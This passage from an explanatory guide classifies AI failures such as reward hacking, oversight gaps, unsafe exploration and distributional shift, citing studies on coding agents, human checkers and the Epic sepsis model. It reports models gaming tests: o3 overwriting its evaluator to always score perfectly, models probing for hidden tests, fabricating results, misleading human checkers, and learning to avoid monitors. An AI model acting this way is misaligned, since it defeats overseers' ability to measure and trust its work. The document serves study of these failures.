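| METR, a task presented as helping scientists with real research | o3 | 14 of 20 attempts |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | GPT-4o | 0.9% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0%, or 37.5% with an instruction not to hack |
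| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5%, or 20.0% with the instruction |
| Anthropic, impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0%, or 31.6% with the instruction |
| Anthropic, impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3%, or 3.8% with the instruction |

The rows don't form a ranking, and comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons between tests. Impossible tasks measure how a model behaves when cheating is the only way to pass, not how often it cheats in ordinary work. Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6 on both of Anthropic's tests. On the screen tasks, Opus 4.6 hacked more often when it was told not to.

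Cheating can also make it impossible to measure a model's ability. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, also reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

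Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed every route by which the solution to a coding problem could leak, then tested whether models would still look for it. Nearly every model did on some problems. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then its stored files, and then the whole disk for a newer copy or the hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, although the tests don't show where the habit came from.

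*Countdown-Code* found lower rates of hacking on a harder set of coding problems, which seems to conflict with Gui's result. But it counted cheating only among programs that passed the visible tests, while Gui counted attempts. Harder problems may lead to more attempts to cheat while making those attempts less likely to succeed.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence about causes. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to reward hack, and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the problems persisted in tasks where the model acted as an agent. So an analyst who finds sabotage that earned no reward should still check whether earlier training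 rewarded cheating. Because Anthropic supplied the information about cheating, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal development.

A low measured rate of reward hacking in a new model can mean that the model cheats less or that it cheats less visibly. METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to avoid the monitor, and recommended closing the loophole instead. OpenAI's reports on its newer models also cover reasoning about grading. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or reward it. Such reasoning is a useful clue but doesn't prove cheating, since a model may also think about grading while doing the task honestly. OpenAI also cautions there that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable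 in other settings.

### Bugs, tampering and honest errors

To identify reward hacking, the analyst needs to show that a flaw in the score made the behaviour more common, because a scorer can be wrong without being exploited. If a bug adds ten points to the cleaning robot's score for every room, the scores are too high, but the bug gives the robot no incentive to clean differently. It would be reward hacking if the bug added ten points only when a bin was upside down and the robot learned to turn bins over.

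Correcting the scorer and running the system again doesn't always settle this, because a trained habit can outlast the loophole that produced it. The models in METR's and Gui's tests received no reward for their scores. METR treats the cheating in its own tests as evidence of what earlier training had taught the models. A stronger test is to train two copies from the same starting point, one with the loophole and one without, and compare how often each cheats.

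Bugs in the training code can look like reward hacking. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an error in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. Under one setting, TRL used an average over a whole text where it should have used a separate value for each token (a word or part of a word). Training therefore adjusted the model incorrectly, but the usual measures of progress looked healthy. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. Reward hacking also produces healthy-looking curves, so the training charts aren't enough to tell the two apart. An independent test of quality may reveal that something is wrong, but someone has to read the code to find this kind of bug.

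Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. In one of METR's examples, o3 replaced the program that evaluated its work with one that always returned a perfect score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* separates tampering from gaming, in which the agent earns an undeserved reward without interfering with the scoring process. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other act. Their view fits the reward hacking class best, but the record should note tampering separately because it has a specific fix. Isolating the scorer from the agent would have stopped o3 from replacing it, but would not stop a robot from covering a mess with a sheet.

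Honest mistakes can also produce a high score and a poor result. On a database task in *SpecBench*, agents often wrote separate code for each type of command. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces failed when a query combined several commands. *SpecBench* contrasts this with a program that memorises the test answers, and does not regard it as deliberate hacking. Reward hacking doesn't require intent, but the distinction is still reasonable, because a working database would also have passed the visible tests and the score therefore gave the agent no reason to prefer the broken one. The agent probably made the mistake for lack of skill.

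Asking the model can help distinguish a mistake from a shortcut. After o3 described its plan to copy the answer in the graphics task, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and the model answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". Like the Replit agent's account of itself, these answers are only supporting evidence.

Some cases remain ambiguous even with a full transcript. In a programming contest task, agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training had probably taught the habit, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. In another task, models used operations the instructions prohibited, and the imperfect scorer often gave them high marks. METR did not count that task because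 the models might have broken the rule to raise their scores or simply forgotten it.

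## Identifying failures of oversight

On RE-Bench, METR's staff read every run of the suspicious tasks. Developers can't do the same for every answer a model gives in training or every decision it makes in use. In a failure of scalable oversight, thorough checks take too many resources to repeat often, so the system either extrapolates from a few of them or learns to satisfy frequent checks that are too weak.

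### Learning when most rewards are hidden

Amodei and colleagues formalise the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent is evaluated on every episode (one complete attempt at the task) but sees the true reward on only a small fraction of them. Those episodes may be selected at random. In the active version, the agent can ask to see the reward wherever it would learn most from it.

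The simplest method, learning only from the scored episodes, is usually very slow. To learn faster, the agent needs easily measured signals that predict the true reward, and it has to learn when those signals are reliable. For example, a cleaning robot might learn when the amount of visible dirt predicts the result of a detailed inspection.

A robot trained with rare inspections can learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot receives 10 points for each clean room and loses 2 for the effort of cleaning it. An inspector examines one room in ten, and the other nine count as clean if no dirt is visible. Cleaning then scores 8 points in every room. Hiding the dirt under a rug takes no effort and scores 0 in inspected rooms and 10 elsewhere, an average of 9, so the robot learns to hide dirt.

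If the inspector examined more than one room in five, hiding would average less than 8 and cleaning would score higher. The designer could also keep the same number of inspections and use their results to correct the guesses about other rooms. Once the inspector had found dirt under a few bulging rugs, rooms with bulging rugs would no longer count as clean in training.

The main class in this example is scalable oversight, because the designer already used the right check in training and hiding dirt increased the reward only because the check was rare. If training had rewarded the absence of visible dirt and included no inspections, the main class would be reward hacking.

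Amodei and colleagues proposed testing the formal setting on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. The test was whether an agent could learn nearly as quickly as one that saw every reward. They then suggested Atari games, where the agent could learn mostly from the score on the screen. In a harder variant, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one, which would test whether it learns to recognise when a proxy stops working.

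### How long rare harm can go unnoticed

Once training ends, insufficient oversight no longer shapes a system's behaviour, but it lets harmful behaviour continue. In such cases, oversight is a contributing class in the incident record.

Suppose a system makes 50,000 decisions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, or five a day. Staff review a random 1% of decisions and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see. On average, they review 0.05 harmful decisions a day and catch 0.04, so the first catch takes an average of 1/0.04 = 25 days. By then the system has made about 125 harmful decisions.

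There is a 37% chance that staff will catch nothing in the first 25 days and a 9% chance that they will catch nothing in the first 60. Two months without a finding is therefore only moderate evidence that the system does less harm than this.

The 80% catch rate may also be optimistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human review, points out that inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. In this example, the whole team encounters only one harmful decision every 20 days. As a system becomes more accurate, its remaining errors become rarer, so finding each one can take more work. False alarms add to that work. If staff flag 1% of harmless decisions, they raise about 125 false alarms for each real catch.

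Targeted review changes the result far more than extra staff would. Suppose a program scores every decision for risk, and the 500 highest-scoring decisions include three of the day's five harmful ones.

| Daily reviews | Share of harmful decisions recognised | Average wait for the first catch | Harmful decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 80% | 25 days | 125 |
| 500 at random | 40% | 50 days | 250 |
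| 1,000 at random | 80% | 12.5 days | About 63 |
| 500 with the highest risk scores | 80% | 10 hours | About 2 |

With targeting, nobody reviews the other two harmful decisions. Staff could move 100 reviews to a random sample of the remaining decisions. Even if the other 400 reviews still included the same three harmful decisions, the random sample would take about 310 days on average to reveal the kind of harm the score misses. Complaints from the people affected would probably arrive sooner.

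*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of targeted review on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for people deciding by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

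These figures also show the limits of using an AI's confidence to choose what people review. They imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences. Roughly 125 of those were among the sentences it was more confident about, which no person would have checked.

### Separating three faults

Oversight can fail because there are too few checks, because reviewers can't judge the work, or because nobody acts on what they find. An analyst can tell these apart by checking whether anyone reviewed each harmful decision and what the reviewer concluded.

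If most of the harmful decisions never reached a reviewer, there were too few checks. In the random-review example, staff would see only one or two of the 125 harmful decisions, so training them to recognise harm better would barely help. If reviewers saw the harmful decisions and approved them, they lacked either the skill or the time to judge them. Giving the same reviewers longer on the same cases would help show which. If reviewers flagged the decisions and the system carried on unchanged, the failure was in how their warnings were handled.

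A shortage of checks is the only oversight failure that fits the scalable oversight class without qualification. Poor judgement by checkers fits if a better judge exists but is too expensive to use often, such as an expert with several hours to spend on a case. Failure to act on a flag doesn't fit, because the judgement was available. OpenAI's handling of its June alert before the Hugging Face attack was close to this last case, although the staff who investigated the alert also misjudged its importance.

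Oversight sometimes fails because a system lacks a check that would have been easy to run. Bajaj describes an Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy didn't allow. No part of the system compared the chatbot's claims with that policy. If that comparison was easy to automate, the airline neglected a check that it had the means to run.

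### Evidence on human checkers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training rewards a model for work that merely looks right to people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually takes its reward from a reward model. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to check answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to check programs, with ten minutes per program.

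In a pilot study, checkers tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, checkers accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%. For answers about passages, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. The models were barely more accurate than before. The programming checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier, but its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a checker wrote.

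Later work casts doubt on part of this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the program giving the reward never saw the passage, and that the model in training usually saw too little of it to work out the answer. The model could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

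Chandna and colleagues then re-ran one of the two passage experiments with the full text, a newer model and instructions to reason step by step. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support this, because the reward hacking disappeared even when they used the newer set-up without the full text, although accuracy stayed low. They didn't repeat the study with human checkers.

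The 2024 experiment still shows that people short of time can become worse at spotting errors when a model's training rewards plausible work, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the reward there came from running tests, although the set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

A quick check can also differ from expert judgement when nobody is misled. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected many that passed SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that grades such changes automatically. They could reject a change because it failed at its main purpose, broke other code or was badly written. This fits the oversight class well because better judges exist but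 have little time.

Expertise doesn't guarantee good checking either. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the ratings its AI system gave to teaching videos and asked experts to verify them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. An organisation can run the same test on its own reviewers and use the measured figure in place of the assumed 80% in the sampling example.

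### Whether AI assistance improves the checking

Jain and colleagues also gave separate groups of people different kinds of help with the sentences the AI was unsure about. Search results and quotations from sources worked best. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw them judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, the quotations did no measurable harm. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong, because they relied on the AI too much.

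People shown quotations raised the accuracy of the combined system from 89.3% to 91.3%. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided people had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall. Analysts therefore can't assume that a tool that helped reviewers in a trial still helps them.

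Assistance can also make each check quicker. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing court cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. The tool raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time for each check by 25.9%. The same staff could then make about 35% more checks, which would shorten the 25-day wait in the sampling example to between 18 and 19 days. This is useful, but targeting could achieve much more.

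In debate, another proposal, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, showing people two opposing AI arguments didn't improve accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for human judges. If the contrast in the title holds generally, a developer who replaces human judges with a weaker, cheaper AI model may lose the benefit of debate.

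### Code review at a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the main version. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

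By April 2026 the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Kind of review | Share of pull requests at first | Share by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
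| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

If these shares and the growth in volume cover the same periods, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the amount of code grew much faster. Approvals without a comment stayed at around half of all pull requests. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, so the fall in the share of pull requests with comments doesn't exactly measure the fall in attention.

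He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although a footnote gives a fall from 91% to 85%. Even at the lower rate, most of the extra code was still being merged. This is little evidence that the code was as good as before, because the company had changed how it decided what to merge.

Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, are more informative because they happen after review. Their share of pull requests fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, since developers would probably have had to undo badly broken code.

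But someone has to notice a defect before reverting the change that caused it, so a low revert rate can mean that the code is good or that nobody has found the faults. The measures also miss outages, code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and defects that appear months later. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI.

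The company had unusually generous AI budgets, so other firms may see smaller changes. The study shows a shortage of human checks, which the company tried to make up for with automated reviewers, but it records no accident for an analyst to classify. Senior engineers could test whether the automated reviewers can judge the code by examining a random sample of merged changes in depth and comparing defects in changes reviewed by people with defects in similar changes reviewed only by AI.

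## Identifying unsafe exploration and distributional shift

A system with the right objective and plenty of checks can still do harm because it knows too little about its surroundings. Unsafe exploration covers harm from trying out actions, and distributional shift covers harm from unfamiliar conditions. Harm belongs in either class only if the training reward already penalised it.

### Why systems explore and how to limit the cost

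Suppose a cleaning robot has used detergent A fifty times with good results and detergent B once with a poor one. If it always chooses the detergent with the better record, it will never use B again, so it can't discover that the poor result was bad luck.

Researchers often describe safe exploration as a constrained problem. The designer gives the system a reward for the task and a separate cost for harm, and the system looks for a policy π that will

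maximise E[total reward under π] while keeping E[total cost under π] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and d is the designer's limit on the average cost. Unlike a penalty subtracted from the reward, which a large enough reward can outweigh, this limit applies no matter how large the reward is.

A limit on average damage still allows a single disaster. Suppose the limit is £1 a day. One robot chips a £1 cup every day, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing a £1,000 flood. Both average £1 a day, which is within the limit, but the second has a 31% chance of causing at least one flood in a year.

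The limit does restrict how likely a disaster can be. If the daily chance of a £1,000 flood were above 1 in 1,000, floods alone would push the average over £1. That may be enough for water damage but not for deaths. To prevent harm that nobody would accept even once, the designer needs a different constraint, such as keeping the system out of situations it can't recover from. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a small helicopter that can experiment freely when it is far enough from the ground for someone to rescue it.

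The robot also has to estimate the average cost from its own trials. If it tries the flood-prone action 500 times, there is a 61% chance that it will see no flood. Its estimate of the cost will then be zero, and it can appear to satisfy the constraint until a flood happens. Information about which actions are dangerous therefore often has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, expert demonstrations or a person who approves risky actions. Human approval brings back the problem of scalable oversight if the system needs to try thousands of actions.

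A simulation in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows how a system can destroy what it depends on before it learns to protect it. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. It learned continually, and nobody reset the forest. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cleared every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out for good.

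The agent's reward was correct, since clearing the forest earned less in the long run. The agent was doing more of what had always worked, in a forest that its own success had changed, rather than testing a doubtful action. The case therefore falls between unsafe exploration and distributional shift.

### Where exploration affects real people

Developers can do much of their exploration in simulators and isolated test environments, but some of it reaches the public.

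Companies run online experiments that show different users different versions of a product. If an algorithm decides who sees which version and learns from the results, it is exploring in the strict sense. When staff choose the versions, as in OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update, the company is experimenting, and any harm is mainly attributable to its decisions.

Continual updating can also lead to unsafe exploration. A model that retrains on recent data changes its behaviour while people rely on it, so each update is effectively a trial on its users unless someone tests it first.

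Developers also train some agents with access to real services. The OpenAI agent that tried to break through a package store on 8 May 2026 was still in training. When an agent has a real network connection, that kind of attempt can harm outsiders.

To identify unsafe exploration, an analyst needs to know whether the system was still learning and whether it chose the action because the result was uncertain. Some algorithms record which actions they chose at random, which makes this easy. Suppose a delivery robot takes a random route on 2% of its trips, and half of its collisions happen on those trips. Collisions are then 49 times as frequent on random routes as on others, which is strong evidence that exploration caused many of them. Running the same robot with random routes switched off would test this.

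Language model agents rarely leave a clear record of when they were exploring. They choose words partly at random in ordinary use too, so randomness alone doesn't show that an agent was exploring. The analyst has to look in the transcript for signs that the agent was testing something, and find out whether the developer used the result in further training.

### Three ways the data can change

Distributional shift can mean several kinds of change. Let x be what the system observes, such as a patient's measurements, and y the outcome it should predict, such as whether the patient has an infection. Then p(y | x) is the probability of y given x.

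- The inputs change when p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. A hospital starts admitting older patients, but any given set of measurements still indicates the same risk. This is covariate shift.
- The frequency of outcomes changes when p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Infections become rarer, but infected patients have the same symptoms as before. This is prevalence shift, or label shift.
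- The relation between inputs and outcomes changes when p(y | x) itself changes. A fever that used to indicate a bacterial infection now usually comes from a virus. This is often called concept shift.

The kinds of shift overlap, because when infections become rarer, a patient with a given fever is also less likely to be infected. In prevalence shift, though, the whole change comes from a change in the number of infected people.

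Each kind of distributional shift needs a different correction. A developer can correct for covariate shift by giving some training examples more weight. If patients over 80 rise from 10% of admissions to 30%, each training example from that age group should count three times. This works badly when the training data contain hardly any such patients, because a few records then get very large weights. It also fails if the relation between measurements and risk has changed.

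### How a change in frequency affects alarms

Prevalence shift, a change in how common positive cases are, can make a detector much less useful without making it worse at telling positive cases from negative ones. A detector's sensitivity is the share of positive cases in which it raises an alarm, and its specificity is the share of negative cases in which it does not. Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 people.

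| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |

In general, if a share p of people have the condition,

share of correct alarms = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The total number of alarms falls from 170 to 114, so staff who only count alarms might think the detector has improved. For 47% of alarms to be correct again at the lower frequency, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 98 to 18 without missing more cases, which requires a specificity of just over 98%. Raising the alarm threshold would remove some false alarms, but the detector would usually miss more cases.

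*Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) describes a similar concern about the Apple Watch, which can detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Many of its users are young and at low risk, so a large share of alerts could be false. In early results from a large study, follow-up recordings confirmed only 34% of the alerts. The others weren't necessarily all false, because this rhythm can come and go.

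### Detecting shift without knowing the outcomes

A hospital may not learn for days or weeks whether a prediction was right. In the meantime, staff can compare recent inputs or predictions with older ones and raise an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

If only the frequency of the condition has changed, the alarm rate is enough to estimate the new frequency, p. With the detector above, the share of people who trigger an alarm is 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), so an alarm rate of 11.4% implies that p is 2%. But if new thermometers read slightly too high, the alarm rate might rise to 24% although 10% of patients still have the condition. The same calculation would then give 20%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that infections had doubled. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that confusing covariate shift with prevalence shift can lead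 to adjustments that make predicted probabilities less accurate.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested monitoring for data shifts on records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. A model predicted whether each patient would die within two weeks, and a monitor compared the distribution of its predictions across hospitals, patient groups and time periods. The monitor detected differences between types of hospital and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After the changes in blood tests, the model's AUC, a measure of accuracy, fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who dies within two weeks than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

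The monitor detected no shift when it treated the COVID-19 period as a whole, but with a 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. The choice of period can therefore determine whether a hospital detects a shift. Subasri and colleagues also found that updating the model after an alarm improved its predictions during the pandemic. The pathology review reports that gain as 0.44 in AUC, which is nearly the whole range between guessing (0.5) and perfect ranking (1.0), so the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. The researchers simulated deployment on old records, and live use could be harder.

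An alarm from a monitor for distributional shift doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two models that read chest X-rays. The researchers changed each model's internal numbers in ways that its final layer ignores, so the predictions stayed essentially identical. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images, for example with blur or noise, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The best signal for predicting harm depended on how they measured harm. The image changes were artificial and both models fell short of the study's own quality standard, so these rates don't apply to hospitals.

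The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs look the same, no monitor of inputs or predictions can detect it, because a fixed model gives the same predictions for the same inputs, whether fevers come from bacteria or a virus. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess clinical AI, points out that averages can also hide a change in a small group of patients. Staff therefore need to check the true outcome for at least a sample of recent cases, including some that raised no alarm.

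### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, an American health-records software company, released a model to predict sepsis in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) but raised alarms in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis.

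Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, blamed the model's inaccuracy on the way Epic had defined sepsis, though distributional shift is also an obvious explanation because the model had moved from the hospitals where Epic developed it to a new one. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic took its cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Those labels set a wrong objective, because a perfect learner trained on them would predict when clinicians recognise sepsis and learn nothing about the cases they miss.

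The two explanations are hard to separate because the Michigan team changed both the hospital and the definition of sepsis. A better test would score the model at Michigan under Epic's own definition. If the AUC returned to about 0.8, the definition would explain most of the gap, but if it stayed low, distributional shift would be more likely. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* provides some independent evidence of shift. It reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. On this evidence, the main class is provisionally reward hacking, because the model could score well on the label without giving the early warning doctors wanted. Distributional shift is a contributing class.

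#### The pandemic and the alarms

The same hospital later had a clearer case of distributional shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter to a medical journal, reports that the University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because it was raising false alarms. COVID-19 had changed which patients were in hospital and what a fever was likely to mean.

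Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alarms in the week three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with alarms in the week three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alarms rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alarm rose from 9% to 21%.

These counts don't show that the extra alarms were false. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. The letter's diagnosis is still plausible because one of its authors chaired the committee that switched the model off and would have seen the staff's complaints. Comparing the share of alarms that were correct before and after the first cases would give firmer evidence.

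Finlayson and colleagues also list common causes of shift, grouped into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. A new scanner can change the images a model receives, and a new payment rule can lead doctors to record sepsis more often. An analyst can use the list to decide what to look for, then use the three kinds of shift to work out how each change affected the model. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals run a model silently in a new setting before showing its predictions to staff, and make it easy for clinicians to report predictions that seem wrong.

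#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. It did better than the original at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers chose an alarm threshold for each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

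| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alarm threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results, since a score of 20 would trigger an alarm at Michigan but not at the other three. The earlier alarm calculation was also limited because it kept specificity fixed, although specificity differed between hospitals. MetroHealth had less than half as much sepsis as Michigan, but a larger share of its alarms were correct because the model had a higher specificity there. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alarms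 would have been correct.

Distributional shift may not explain these differences, because every site had adjusted the model to its own patients before using it. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in complex patients and when it begins during a hospital stay. An analyst could test this by training a new model entirely on Michigan's recent records. If the new model did no better, the problem would probably be that the cases are hard, and more data of the same kind would help little.

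The accuracy figures may also be too favourable. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered tests and given antibiotics, so it left out cases that nobody treated. It also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, and these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Even so, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

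An unfamiliar input sometimes explains only part of an accident, as in the Uber and Tesla crashes, where decisions by people and companies also contributed.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A system under distributional shift often just performs badly, like a speech recogniser that can't make out words through noise. In goal misgeneralisation, the system keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often without collecting it.

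Shah and colleagues define the failure, for any learning system, as a case where a model could achieve the intended goal in the new situation but its behaviour fits a different goal. "Could" means that a little extra training or a better prompt would be enough. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

One of their examples shows that a skilled system with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that has lost its skill. An agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide skilfully, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent moving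 at random.

An agent can learn the wrong goal simply because its training rounds are too short. Another agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it in rounds of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in rounds of 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples than it could have. An agent trained in rounds of 100 steps, which were long enough for it to see the monsters disappear, behaved almost exactly like one trained in rounds of 200.

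#### Why it is hard to classify

Goal misgeneralisation belongs under distributional shift because the training reward is correct. The coin agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. But in every training level, an agent trying to reach the end would have earned the same reward as one trying to get the coin, so training favoured neither goal. An observer who saw the agent only in levels where the coin had been moved might reasonably think the designer had rewarded reaching the end.

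The analyst can test whether the harmful behaviour scores well under the original reward, as with any suspected wrong objective. The coin agent gets no reward for running past the coin, so its failure is a case of distributional shift.

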